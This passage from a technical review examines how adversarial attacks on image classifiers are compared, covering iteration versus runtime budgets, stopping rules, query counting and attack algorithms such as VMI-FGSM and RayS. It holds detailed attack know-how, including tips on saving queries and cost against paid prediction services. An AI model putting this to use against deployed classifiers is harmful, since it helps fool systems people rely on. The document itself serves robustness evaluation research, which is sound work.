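to the ordinary gradient ∇L(x), where x′ is a random nearby image and E is the average over such images. The ordinary gradient cancels out in the sum, so the attack effectively follows the average gradient of the neighbourhood. This makes it less likely to exploit a peculiarity of the surrogate at one exact point.

DIM and DEM are the older baselines among attacks that transform the input. DIM randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. DEM averages the gradients of several images transformed in this way. The next table compares them with the attacks listed after them, which are roughly in order of publication. The averages cover all 13 models and defences, including ResNet-50 itself.

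| Older attack | Average success rate | Later attacks in its group | Later attacks with a lower average |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMI-FGSM | 52.7% | 21 | 10 |
| DIM | 49.6% | 18 | 5 |
| DEM | 68.1% | 15 | 7 |

Nearly half of the attacks listed after VMI-FGSM perform worse than it. Wang and colleagues single out AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, which average 36.3% and 39.9%. Even MI-FGSM, an older attack that VMI-FGSM extends, scores 38.3%, slightly higher than AI-FGTM. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to unfair comparisons. They also note that several papers on input transformations compared their attacks with gradient-based ones, which are usually weaker, so a new transformation can beat those without improving on DEM.

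The benchmark still shows considerable progress. Thirteen of the 18 attacks listed after DIM have a higher average than DIM, and one of them, OPS, reaches 91.2%. MEF, the best gradient-based attack, reaches 77.5%. But a paper's claim to have beaten earlier attacks doesn't reliably show which methods were responsible for this progress.

An attack can also be useful without being the strongest. I-FGS²M averages only 31.4%, far below VMI-FGSM, but it improves on the 27.7% average of I-FGSM, the basic attack it modifies. It might therefore help in combination with other attacks, though Wang and colleagues did not test combinations of attacks from different groups. The case for AI-FGTM is weaker on these results, because it uses momentum but does no better than the ordinary momentum attack.

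Small differences should not decide a ranking, because with 1,000 images the sampling error of a single success rate can be about 1.6 percentage points. The average over 13 targets is more stable, but all 13 results come from the same images and usually the same surrogate. Foolmix, at 53.1%, is not clearly better than VMI-FGSM, at 52.7%. Shared settings can also disadvantage an attack designed for different ones, for example if it needs more than the 10 iterations that Wang and colleagues allow in untargeted tests.

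### Equal weights and untargeted baselines

The same benchmark tests whether complicated ways of combining surrogates are better than treating them equally. Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and Inception-v3 as surrogates. Their published averages include these four models, on which nearly every attack succeeds. The last column below covers only the nine models and defences that the attacks had not used.

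| Method of combining surrogates | Published average | Average without the four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 66.8% | 52.2% |
| AdaEA | 67.1% | 52.6% |
| SVRE | 66.2% | 51.4% |
| SMER | 65.3% | 51.7% |
| CWA | 59.7% | 43.2% |

AdaEA changes the weight given to each surrogate during the attack, SVRE reduces the variation between the surrogates' gradients, and SMER learns the weights with reinforcement learning. All three are within one percentage point of equal weights on the unfamiliar models. CWA, which looks for flat regions of the loss that different surrogates share, does nine points worse than equal weights.

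The results of Wang and colleagues don't support their claim that simple averaging is suboptimal and that these four methods outperform it. Three of the four have lower averages, and AdaEA leads by only 0.3 points. MBA, another method in the benchmark, does clearly better, with a published average of 74.1%. It samples many variants of a surrogate instead of adjusting how a few fixed surrogates are weighted. This suggests that a more varied set of surrogates helps more than better weighting. The finding in *TransferBench* is consistent with this, although it concerns weights and other adjustments that depend on the target model's outputs.

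Wang and colleagues' targeted results also do not support their conclusion that input transformations designed for targeted attacks generally beat those designed for untargeted ones. The best attack in their table is L2T, which they list among the untargeted methods. It chooses a combination of image transformations at each iteration and averages 56.6% when given a target label. Everywhere Attack, the strongest of the four methods designed for targeted attacks, averages 41.3%. Those four methods have a mean of 20.7%, compared with 31.9% for the five untargeted ones. Evaluations of a new targeted attack should therefore include untargeted attacks adapted to the targeted setting as well as earlier targeted attacks.

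Simply combining results from different benchmarks won't settle these rankings, because the benchmarks don't all define success the same way. Zheng and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the target model changes its earlier answer, while Wang and colleagues count any wrong label.

### When the baseline runs badly

A baseline can also lose because its code is slow or contains an error, or because its settings are poor. Implementations of the same attack can differ in efficiency, and researchers often use the original code for one attack and a software library for another.

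In their hard-label tests, Tashiro and colleagues used the Foolbox library's version of the Boundary Attack because it was more efficient than the original. This made their claim for ODS more credible, since a slower baseline would probably have made the improvement look larger. ODS reduced the attack's median untargeted perturbation after 10,000 queries from 4.30 to 0.57. They took HopSkipJump from another library and used Sign-OPT's original code, both with default settings. HopSkipJump reached 1.79 and Sign-OPT 2.01, and better settings for Sign-OPT might reverse that small difference.

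Sometimes a baseline cannot be reproduced. Suya and colleagues tried to run a Bayesian optimisation attack by Ru and colleagues, but the published code was extremely slow, the attack did not succeed, and the original authors did not respond to questions about it. Suya and colleagues therefore used a different implementation, although the success rates reported for the original were higher. If they had reported the failed runs as the attack's performance, almost any competitor would have looked better.

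## Should transfer attacks be compared at equal iterations or at equal time?

Evaluators usually run every transfer attack for the same number of iterations, so most rankings don't penalize an attack for being slow. Suya and colleagues argue that this practice disadvantages some attacks more than others, and that evaluators should instead give all attacks the same amount of time. In their tests, this change reversed the order of two attacks.

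### The customary limits

Untargeted transfer attacks usually run for 10 iterations. Liu and Wang still use 10 in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025), as do Wang and colleagues in their 2026 benchmark. For targeted attacks, Suya and colleagues found no standard because few papers tested them, so they adopted the 40 iterations of the MI-FGSM paper. Longer runs were already normal in work devoted to targeted attacks. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) and *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) both report results after 300 iterations, and Wang and colleagues also chose 300 for targeted attacks.

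Suya and colleagues call the limit of 40 arbitrary. They note that published tests of different iteration counts stopped at 30, and that Richards and colleagues, who ran 1,000 steps, gave no results for the steps in between. (*Logit Margin Matters* does give such results, for 20, 100 and 300 iterations.)

Comparing attacks at equal iterations can be unfair because iterations can take different amounts of computation. An iteration is one change to the image, and the designer of an attack decides how much computation comes before that change. A designer could even count ten steps of the basic attack as one iteration. With a limit of 10 iterations, the relabelled attack would take 100 steps and would probably get a different success rate, although it contains no new idea.

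### What the variants add to the basic step

As *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) describes, each iteration of the basic attack, I-FGSM, runs a forward pass through the surrogate to compute its output and loss, then a backward pass to compute the gradient. Together, the two passes make up one gradient computation.

Momentum adds almost nothing to this cost. MI-FGSM keeps a running sum of gradients:

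g(t+1) = μ · g(t) + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

It then moves each colour value in the direction of the sign of g(t+1). The division gives all gradients the same total size, and μ controls how quickly the weight of earlier gradients decays. Liu and Wang use μ = 1, so the weight doesn't decay. Suppose the scaled gradients for one colour value are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 in three successive iterations. The basic attack reverses direction at the third step, while MI-FGSM keeps increasing the value because the sum is 0.4. MI-FGSM needs one extra addition per colour value, which takes very little time compared with a pass through a neural network.

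Input diversity, the random resizing and padding in DIM, also adds little computation, because the attack still needs only one gradient per iteration. MIDI-FGSM combines input diversity with momentum.

Other variants compute more before each step. Admix mixes the image with a second image from another class, so that the gradient depends less on the details of one picture. It needs at least five forward passes per iteration, according to *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*. SMI-FGSM, the spatial momentum attack, stabilises the gradient with information from different regions of the image, and SMIMI-FGSM adds ordinary momentum. VMI-FGSM averages gradients at nearby points. With the 20 points that Liu and Wang use, it computes 21 gradients per iteration.

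| Attack | Addition to the basic step | Cost of one iteration |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Running sum of gradients | One gradient |
| MIDI-FGSM | Running sum, random resizing and padding | One gradient |
| Admix | Mixing with images of other classes | At least five forward passes |
| SMI-FGSM | Gradient information from different regions | Nearly twice the time of MIDI-FGSM |
| VMI-FGSM | Average over 20 nearby points | 21 gradients |

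The figure for SMI-FGSM comes from the timings of Suya and colleagues.

These differences affect the previous section's comparison with VMI-FGSM. If Wang and colleagues also used 20 nearby points, VMI-FGSM's 10 iterations took 210 gradients per image, while MI-FGSM's took 10. IE-FGSM, one of the later attacks that did worse than VMI-FGSM, averages only two gradients per iteration. It reached 43.1%, about ten points less than VMI-FGSM, but would have used about a tenth of the computation. The benchmark doesn't show which would do better with equal computation.

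The extra computation can still be worthwhile. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) compares its attack, BMAT, with a version of PGD given enough extra iterations to have a similar computing budget. Raising PGD to 40 iterations made its results worse, which the paper attributes to overfitting, while BMAT achieved a gain of 41.45%. Some of the paper's other tests use semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, so the size of this gain may not apply to image classifiers. Still, matching computing budgets helps show whether an improvement comes from the method or from longer computation, which a test at equal iterations cannot do.

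### Success within a given time

Let A(k) be an attack's success rate after k iterations, and let c be the number of seconds that one iteration takes. The runtime-adjusted success rate after t seconds is then

R(t) = A( ⌊t / c⌋ )

The brackets mean the attacker rounds down to a whole number of iterations. For example, suppose attack F takes half a second per iteration, attack S takes one second, and their success rates are as follows.

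| Iterations | Attack F | Attack S |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 36% |
| 40 | 48% | 55% |
| 80 | 63% | 68% |
| 160 | 70% | 74% |
| 320 | 71% | 75% |

Attack S is better in every row. With equal time, however, F gets twice as many iterations.

| Time | Attack F | Attack S |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 48% | 36% |
| 40 seconds | 63% | 55% |
| 80 seconds | 70% | 68% |
| 160 seconds | 71% | 74% |

Attack F is now better up to 80 seconds, and S overtakes it somewhere between 80 and 160 seconds. Early in the run, the attack whose success rate rises faster per second is ahead, but once both curves have flattened, the one with the higher plateau is ahead regardless of speed. A single time limit can therefore be as arbitrary as a single iteration limit, unless the attacker's situation determines it.

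Suya and colleagues justify comparing attacks at equal time by what attackers want, which is the highest success rate they can get within any limits on their time or hardware. An attacker who is in no hurry has no reason to stop after 40 iterations if more would help. They cite an analysis of real attacks by Apruzzese and colleagues, who found that attackers prefer methods that work, take little effort and are easy to automate, and that the relevant measure is the total effort.

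### Thirty minutes per batch

To test how much the choice matters, Suya and colleagues collected 20 attacks that extend I-FGSM and selected 11 with widely differing running times. They used 100 ImageNet images that all the target models classified correctly, a perturbation budget of 16/255, and the four surrogates listed earlier for their transfer experiments. They ran the attacks on one Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, in batches of five images so that every attack would fit in the card's 11 GB of memory. They ran nothing else on the machine, because other jobs could have distorted the timings.

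They first ran the targeted attacks for 100 iterations, then ran them again for 30 minutes per batch. That is six minutes per image, or ten hours for each attack on all 100 images. After every iteration, they tested the current images on the target model, which gave a curve of success rate by iteration.

With DenseNet-201 as the target, most attacks continued to improve after 40 iterations. SMI-FGSM was slightly ahead of MIDI-FGSM at equal iterations, even after 100 iterations. But MIDI-FGSM was nearly twice as fast per iteration, and it was ahead at equal time. Its lead over Admix was also much larger at equal time than at equal iterations.

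The longer runs changed the size of the differences even more than the order. MIDI-FGSM rose from under 20% at the usual 40 iterations to nearly 80%, and it reached that level in less time than Admix took for 40 iterations. SMIMI-FGSM, one of the strongest attacks, rose only from about 75% to about 85%. The gap between these two attacks shrank from more than 55 percentage points to roughly five or ten, so most of the gap at 40 iterations came from how quickly the attacks started.

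### Could the reversal be chance?

With only 100 images, success rates are imprecise. If an attack succeeds on a share p of n randomly chosen images, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

For p = 0.75 and n = 100, this gives 75% plus or minus 8.5 percentage points. With the 1,000 images that Wang and colleagues use, the margin would be plus or minus 2.7 points.

The rise of MIDI-FGSM from under 20% to nearly 80% is far too large to be explained by the choice of images. The reversal between MIDI-FGSM and SMI-FGSM is weaker evidence. Suya and colleagues describe MIDI-FGSM as only slightly worse at equal iterations, so it might have matched or beaten SMI-FGSM on a different set of 100 images. The difference in speed doesn't depend on the choice of images in this way, and would favour MIDI-FGSM at equal time whichever attack did better at equal iterations.

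Testing two attacks on the same images allows a more precise comparison, because only the images on which exactly one attack succeeds show which is better. Suppose attack A fools the classifier on five images where attack B fails, and B never succeeds where A fails. If each attack were equally likely to be the one that succeeded on each of these five images, a split this uneven would occur with a probability of 2 · (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. A five-point lead on 100 images therefore cannot be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even in this best case for A. A six-to-nil split would be significant, at 3.1%, but the lead has to be larger if the attacks disagree on more images.

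Some attacks make random choices, such as how to resize the image, so their results vary between runs. *Logit Margin Matters* reports the average of five runs. Averaging reduces this variation but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of images.

### The size of the steps

Suya and colleagues set the step size to ε/T, where T is the number of iterations. They give T as 40 for targeted attacks, which makes each step 0.4/255. They do not say whether they changed the step size for the longer runs of 100 iterations or 30 minutes.

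If they had recalculated the step size for 100 iterations, each step would have been 0.16/255. After 40 iterations, no colour value could have changed by more than 6.4/255, well below the budget of 16/255, and the result would have looked worse than an ordinary 40-iteration attack. They probably kept the step size at 0.4/255, because nobody can know beforehand how many iterations will fit into 30 minutes and they treat the values at 40 iterations as the standard results.

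Even so, steps of 0.4/255 are so small that a colour value can reach the edge of the budget by the fortieth iteration only if it moves in the same direction every time. With the 1.6/255 steps of Wang and colleagues, it can get there in 10. Short steps may therefore partly explain the low success rate of MIDI-FGSM at 40 iterations. Running it for 40 iterations with steps of 1.6/255 would show how much. If this raised its success rate considerably, tuning the step size would improve the attack with less computation than running it for longer.

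### Running until convergence

*On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) showed that short runs underestimate targeted attacks. The leading methods of the time used additional data to train one or more models for every class the attacker might want. The paper found that simple attacks without this training could transfer surprisingly well. Researchers had overlooked this mainly because they stopped the attacks after a few iterations, before convergence. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), even I-FGSM with simple additions can easily achieve high targeted transferability with enough iterations.

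Zhao and colleagues also replaced the usual loss for targeted attacks, the cross-entropy −log p, with −z. Here p is the surrogate's probability for the target label, and z is the raw score for that label before the surrogate converts its scores into probabilities. When p reaches 0.99, the cross-entropy is only 0.01 and can barely fall further. The raw score has no upper limit, so the attack can keep raising it even when p is close to 1. According to the survey, this change improved targeted transfer by a very large margin.

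*Logit Margin Matters* tested this attack, combined with momentum, input diversity and a technique called TI, on 1,000 images with one surrogate at a time. For one pair of surrogate and target, success rose from 31.4% after 20 iterations to 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. For a much harder pair, it rose from 3.4% to 9.9% and then 11.6%. In both cases, most of the improvement came between 20 and 100 iterations. A limit of 20 or 40 would stop the attack while its success rate is still rising steeply, when small differences in how fast attacks converge have a large effect on their ranking.

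Running attacks to convergence shows which one eventually reaches the highest success rate, while giving them equal time shows which one has the highest rate at the deadline. In the same passage, Suya and colleagues recommend running attacks until their success rates plateau and using runtime as the common measure. With 30 minutes per batch, the two tests may well give the same result for fast attacks such as MIDI-FGSM, whose success rate had settled between 70% and 80%. The results can differ for an attack that is still improving when the time runs out.

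Running an attack to convergence is also a poor goal when the attack gets worse with more iterations, as PGD did in BMAT's tests. In that case, the fairest baseline is the old attack at its best number of iterations, which may be fewer than its budget allows. But an attacker has to find that number without seeing the target model's outputs.

### When should the attacker stop?

An attacker who cannot query the target can observe only the surrogates, and stopping as soon as the image fools all of them can be much too early. In tests by Suya and colleagues, success on the surrogates reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target was still low and kept rising for a long time.

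The first image that the surrogates classify as the desired label probably lies just across their decision boundaries but not yet across the target model's. Further iterations don't change the surrogates' predicted label, but they raise the surrogates' scores for it and move the image further from their boundaries, which makes it more likely to cross the target's boundary too.

Another rule is to continue until the loss on the surrogates stops improving. This would have worked fairly well for a targeted SMIMI-FGSM attack on DenseNet-201. Its success on the target levelled off after about 500 to 750 seconds while the surrogate loss kept falling slightly, so the attacker would have wasted some time but lost little success. Against one robust target, however, the success of the untargeted version peaked after about ten iterations, although the surrogate loss kept improving until the end of the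 run. Waiting for the loss to converge would have made that attack weaker. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained cannot tell which case applies, and Suya and colleagues advise against relying on either rule.

White-box attacks don't have this problem, because the attacker can test each image on the target. AttackBench, a benchmark of white-box attacks (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Evaluators*), keeps the best perturbation an attack finds within its budget, even if later ones are worse. Doing the same when testing transfer attacks would use information that the attacker lacks.

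Reporting the highest success rate from a run can greatly overstate an attack's success. The success rate of MIDI-FGSM fluctuated between 70% and 80% late in the run, so an evaluator who reports the peak would credit it with 80%, while an attacker who stopped at a low point would get 70%. Choosing the best iteration separately for each image exaggerates success even more. Suppose 75 of 100 images fool the target after iteration 90 and 75 after iteration 100, but the 25 failures are different images each time. Every image has then succeeded at least once, so an evaluator who counts any success would report 100%. To get this result, an attacker would have to send two versions of each image and learn whether the first had worked. An attacker who can do that has interactive access and should also consider hybrid attacks.

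Publishing the whole curve is harmless because it shows the success rate at every stopping point. The problem arises only when an evaluator uses the target model's outputs to choose one point and still reports the attack as query-free.

### Predicting which images will transfer

The attacker could choose the stopping point with another local model. With four surrogates, for instance, they could build the images on three and test them on the fourth after each iteration. The real attack would then stop at the iteration with the highest success rate. This leaves one fewer surrogate for building the images, and it works only if the reserved model behaves like the target. Testing on an ordinary classifier would probably not have shown that success against the robust target peaks after ten iterations.

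A measurement by Liu and Wang could help an attacker without a spare model. They noticed that adversarial perturbations often stop working if someone shifts them by a few pixels relative to the image, although the shifted perturbation looks almost the same to a person. They call a perturbation's resistance to such shifts its local invariance:

I(x, δ, k) = (1 / (2k + 1)²) · Σ 1[ f′(x) ≠ f′(x + shifted δ) ]

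Here f′ is the surrogate, and the sum covers every shift of up to k pixels horizontally and vertically, including no shift. With k = 1 there are nine positions, and if the perturbation changes the surrogate's prediction in six of them, its local invariance is 6/9, or 0.67.

Liu and Wang measured local invariance for a range of transfer attacks, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and k = 5. Attacks that transferred better often had higher local invariance. The measure also distinguishes between images that get the same result on a simple success test, since an image can fool the surrogate in its original position but fail in most of the others. An attacker can compute it without queries, although k = 5 requires 121 forward passes for each candidate image.

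Liu and Wang's evidence concerns average differences between attacks, so it does not show that local invariance can identify the best iteration of a single attack, or which of several candidate images will fool a particular target. A simple test would be to save the images from every tenth iteration, choose the one with the highest local invariance, and compare its success rate with that of the last image. Liu and Wang instead used their finding to build a better attack. It averages the gradients of several randomly shifted perturbations, so each of its iterations takes more computation than one of MI-FGSM.

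### Seconds or gradient computations?

The main objection to measuring time is that it depends on the hardware and the code. If a new graphics card runs every attack s times as fast, the success rate after t seconds becomes

R_new(t) = R_old( s · t )

In the earlier example, attack F leads after 80 seconds. On a card twice as fast, S leads after 80 seconds, because both attacks get as far as they did in 160 seconds on the old card. Two laboratories could therefore use the same time limit and get opposite rankings without either making a mistake. The difference can be even less predictable if the new card speeds up some operations more than others.

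Batch size can also distort the timings. Suya and colleagues used batches of five so that the most memory-intensive attacks would fit on the GPU. This probably put attacks that need less memory at a disadvantage, because they could have processed more images at once and might have taken less time per image.

Counting passes through the model avoids these problems. AttackBench gives each attack a fixed budget of forward and backward passes, so another laboratory can apply the same limit on different hardware. Liu and Wang's timings suggest that counts can substitute well for time when attacks do similar work. They timed an exact version of their attack that computes a gradient for every possible shift.

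| Largest shift (k) | Gradients per iteration | Seconds per image | Seconds divided by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.070 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.69 | 0.077 |
| 3 | 49 | 3.78 | 0.077 |
| 6 | 169 | 13.07 | 0.077 |

The time per gradient is almost constant, so a ranking of these versions by gradient count would closely match a ranking by time.

Counts of iterations or passes are less reliable when attacks do different kinds of work. A gradient takes longer to compute on a large surrogate than on a small one, and some attacks spend time on operations outside the surrogate. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* found that much of the computation in successive iterations is redundant. An attack that reused some of this computation would take less time per iteration than a count of passes suggests.

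Recent papers report running times more often than earlier ones did, and some of the differences are large. *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) reports that 50 iterations of the DiffPGD attack took about 23 seconds on images of 256 by 256 pixels, while 50 iterations of the paper's own attack, ScorePGD, took about 2 seconds. In the 5 seconds that DiffPGD needs for 10 iterations, ScorePGD could run about 125, an advantage that a comparison at equal iterations would hide.

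Differences in running time can also be small. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* reports that its method, SU, had an average targeted success rate 6% higher than ODI's and took 2.3 seconds compared with 2.6, so a longer running time cannot explain why SU did better. For BMAT, increasing two internal settings to 3 raised the average running time from 1.96 to 2.91 seconds and the average gain in success from 21.2% to 35.3%. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much a simpler attack would improve if given the same amount.

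Counts of seconds or passes leave out any model training done before the attack unless the evaluator adds it. This matters for the methods that Zhao and colleagues criticised, which train a separate model for each target class. Suppose training takes 10 hours and the trained model then produces an adversarial image almost instantly, while an iterative attack takes six minutes per image. The trained model saves time only if the attacker wants more than 100 adversarial images for that class. Producing one image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 10,000 hours of training, compared with 100 hours for the iterative attack.

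## Is the number of queries the right measure of cost?

Researchers usually compare query-based attacks by success rate and number of queries. But attacks that make the same number of queries can differ greatly in running time, as can attacks that run for the same number of iterations. One attack may do almost no computation on the attacker's computer before each query, while another computes for several seconds. The number of queries still matters in its own right, so evaluators can't simply replace it with a time limit.

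### Why evaluators count queries

Queries matter to attackers because of the prices, rate limits and risk of detection discussed earlier. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) adds the time spent waiting for an answer. Counting queries is also practical because the count doesn't depend on the evaluator's hardware.

Suya and colleagues point out that local runtime may matter more when the attacker has the encrypted model on their own machine, and they recommend reporting it alongside the query count. The count also gives every query equal weight, although some can have much worse consequences than others.

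### RayS

Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, designed a hard-label attack for the ℓ∞ norm that needs very little local computation. Like GuidedRay, which builds on it, RayS represents a perturbation as a size r multiplied by a pattern d of plus and minus ones. For an untargeted attack, each pattern has a distance to the decision boundary:

g(d) = the smallest r for which f(x + r · d) ≠ y

RayS looks for a pattern with a small g(d) and succeeds once this distance is no larger than ε. An image with 150,528 colour values has 2¹⁵⁰'⁵²⁸ possible patterns, so the attack changes many signs at once:

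1. It starts with a plus sign at every colour value, then reverses all the signs in one block.
2. It sends the image with the new pattern at the smallest r found so far. If the target still gives the correct label, the attack discards the new pattern.
3. If the label is wrong, the attack uses a binary search to find how far it can reduce r with the new pattern, and keeps the pattern if r falls.
4. After trying every block, it halves the block size and starts again.

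The check in the second step saves many queries. Suppose the best r so far is 0.2 and the attack measures distances to within 0.001. Each query of a binary search halves the remaining interval, so the search takes eight queries. With the check, the attack uses only one query on a reversal that doesn't help and nine on one that passes.

The binary searches still use many queries, and Liu and colleagues identify them as the main inefficiency that ADBA removes. They accounted for 64% of RayS's queries in a test reported in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023). The local computation is little more than reversing signs and comparing numbers, and it doesn't slow down as the attack goes on.

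### Bayesian optimisation

*Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget Regimes* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2020) observed that papers on query-limited attacks typically allowed 10,000 or 100,000 queries per image. Its Bayes attack was designed for budgets of up to 1,000 but does much more computation to choose each query.

The attack gives a perturbation the value 0 if it fools the target and −1 if it doesn't. A Gaussian process, a kind of statistical model, uses the answers so far to predict the value of any untested perturbation and to estimate how uncertain that prediction is. The attack then sends the perturbation with the highest expected improvement:

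EI(δ) = E[ max( h(δ) − h*, 0 ) ]

Here h(δ) is the unknown value of the perturbation δ, h* is the best value so far, and E is the average over the model's predictions. After each query, the attack updates the model and chooses the next perturbation.

Every answer before the first success is −1, so the answers don't show which failed perturbation came closest to succeeding. The model still helps because its predictions are more uncertain for perturbations that differ from all the earlier ones. This steers the attack away from near-copies of failed perturbations.

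Bayesian optimisation works badly when there is a separate variable for every colour value in an image. For the ℓ∞ norm, Shukla and colleagues therefore search for a coarse pattern of at most 18 by 18 cells in each of the three colour channels, or 972 numbers in total, and enlarge it to the size of the image.

The computation grows with the number of queries because the Gaussian process uses a kernel matrix of the similarities between all pairs of earlier queries. After n queries the matrix has n² entries, and the standard exact calculation takes time roughly proportional to n³. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 queries enlarges the matrix from one million to 100 million entries and makes one full calculation take about 1,000 times as long. Suya and colleagues report that the attack becomes extremely slow and uses a huge amount of memory at high query counts.

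### Averages that leave out the failures

Shukla and colleagues tested their attack on Inception-v3 with an ε of 0.05 and a limit of 1,000 queries. It succeeded on 44.3% of the images with an average of 72 queries, while Sign-OPT succeeded on 7.5% with an average of 706. They claim that across their ℓ∞ tests the attack needs 10 to 20 times fewer queries than existing methods.

Both averages cover only the images on which each attack succeeded. If each failure counts as 1,000 queries, the averages over all images are 589 for the Bayes attack and 978 for Sign-OPT, a ratio of only 1.7. The Bayes attack is still clearly better than Sign-OPT in this test, but most of its apparent saving in queries comes from leaving out the images on which it failed.

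The same error can reverse a ranking. Chen and Gu tested four hard-label attacks on Inception-v3 with the same ε and a limit of 10,000 queries. The last column below counts each failure as 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Success rate | Average over successes | Average over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 23.7% | 652 | 7,785 |
| RayS | 98.9% | 748 | 850 |
| OPT | 21.9% | 2,376 | 8,330 |
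| Sign-OPT | 39.9% | 2,625 | 7,057 |

When queries are averaged over successful attacks only, HopSkipJump looks more efficient than RayS, and OPT looks more efficient than Sign-OPT. Both rankings reverse when the average includes every image. Chen and Gu themselves warn about this effect, using OPT and Sign-OPT as the example.

Average query counts over successful attacks are comparable only if the attacks succeed on nearly the same images. Averaging over all images avoids this problem but makes the result depend on the query limit. If HopSkipJump were allowed 100,000 queries per image and succeeded on no additional images, its average would rise from 7,785 to about 76,000.

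A curve of success rate against queries avoids both problems. Let A(q) be the share of images on which an attack has succeeded within q queries. With a limit of Q queries,

average over all images = Σ ( 1 − A(q) ), for q from 0 to Q − 1

The average is therefore the area above the curve, up to the limit. Two very different curves can have the same area above them, but plotting both shows which attack is ahead at any budget and where the curves cross.

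Even a median gives one point on such a curve. In Chen and Gu's test, RayS's successful attacks took a median of 370 queries, so it succeeded on about 49% of all images within that many. The Bayes attack succeeded on only 44.3% within 1,000 queries, against the same network with the same ε. The two tests used different random samples of 1,000 images, but these results suggest that RayS overtakes the Bayes attack before 370 queries.

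Shukla and colleagues did not make this comparison. They mentioned RayS in their review of earlier work and noted that it suits only the ℓ∞ norm, but they omitted it from their ℓ∞ tests. They used Sign-OPT as the state of the art, although Chen and Gu had attributed Sign-OPT's weak ℓ∞ results to its design for the ℓ₂ norm.

### Queries against running time

Suya and colleagues ran the missing comparison between the Bayes attack and RayS, which had appeared at the same conference a year earlier. They tested untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, using the query limits from the original papers, which were 1,000 for the Bayes attack and 10,000 for RayS. They left out targeted attacks because they couldn't get the Bayes attack to succeed within its limit.

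Suya and colleagues then repeated the experiment with full scores. Shukla and his coauthors had already published a score-based attack of this kind in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, and reported that it reduced queries by up to 80% at low budgets. Suya and colleagues compared the full-score version with Square Attack, the random search that changes one patch at a time.

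| Feedback | Better at few queries | Better for a given local runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-label | Bayes attack | RayS |
| Full-score | Square Attack | Square Attack |

With hard labels, the better attack depends on whether the attacker is short of queries or local computing time. The Bayes attack does better with few queries, while RayS reaches a much higher success rate in the same local time. With full scores, Square Attack does better on both measures, even though Bayesian optimisation was designed for few queries. The 2019 paper could not have included Square Attack, which appeared about two months later, but anyone who now relies on the paper's claim for low query budgets would choose the weaker attack.

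The hard-label result is less certain than it appears in the table. Suya and colleagues describe the Bayes attack's success rate as consistently higher than RayS's at low query counts. If that lead lasted until 1,000 queries, it would be hard to reconcile with the published figures, in which RayS is already ahead at 370 queries. Suya and colleagues' general setup used a slightly larger ε of 16/255 and only 100 images, which gives a margin of error of almost ten percentage points for a success rate near 50%. These differences may explain part of the disagreement.

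### Images that fall to the first query

In the full-score test, Square Attack succeeded on about 35% of the images with its first query, before it had received any feedback. A single random pattern was enough to make the classifier misclassify these images. These successes show how fragile the classifier is on some images, but they are not evidence that the attack searches well.

Such images make weak attacks look better and reduce the differences between strong ones. To measure what the search contributes, an evaluator could remove the share that falls to one random pattern:

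success on the remaining images = ( A(q) − A(1) ) / ( 1 − A(1) )

If A(1) is 35%, removing that 35% of images lowers total success rates of 80% and 90% to 69% and 85%. An attack with a total success rate of 35% would score zero. For a fair comparison, the evaluator should remove the same images for every attack.

Easy images also distort averages and medians. If an attack succeeds on 70% of the images and half of those successes take only one query, its median over successes can be one query. The Bayes attack's average of 72 queries on Inception-v3 probably reflects a similar effect. That average implies that at least 85% of its successes came within the first 500 queries, although it could use 1,000.

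Local runtimes have the same problem, since an attack that stops after one random pattern does almost no computation. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that both hard-label attacks took close to zero seconds on a significant fraction of the images. The difference in speed between the Bayes attack and RayS must therefore come from the harder images.

### Adding local time and response time

A simple model combines the two costs. If an attack sends q queries one after another, the target takes L seconds to answer each, and the attacker's computer needs c seconds to prepare each, then

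total time = q · (L + c)

Suppose attack A needs 200 queries and five seconds of local computation per query, while attack B needs 800 queries and 0.01 seconds per query.

| Response time (L) | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 seconds | 1,002 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 1,400 seconds | 1,608 seconds |

Attack B is more than 60 times as fast when the target answers almost immediately, but slower when each answer takes two seconds. The two total times are equal when

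L = ( q_A · c_A − q_B · c_B ) / ( q_B − q_A )

which is about 1.65 seconds here. At the older Google price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, attack B's 600 extra queries would also cost 90 cents per image.

Gupta and colleagues provide measurements for a similar calculation. Their attack, STROKE, covers a small part of the image with coloured rectangles and uses the target's scores to decide which ones to keep. They compared it with two other attacks that change a small area, IMPACT and Patch-RS, on the same graphics card with ResNet-50 as the target. Their query averages include failed attacks, counting each as 10,000 queries, the limit. The last column adds a hypothetical response time of 0.1 seconds per query.

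| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Measured seconds per image | Seconds per image with slower answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 | 80 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 | 106 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 | 156 |

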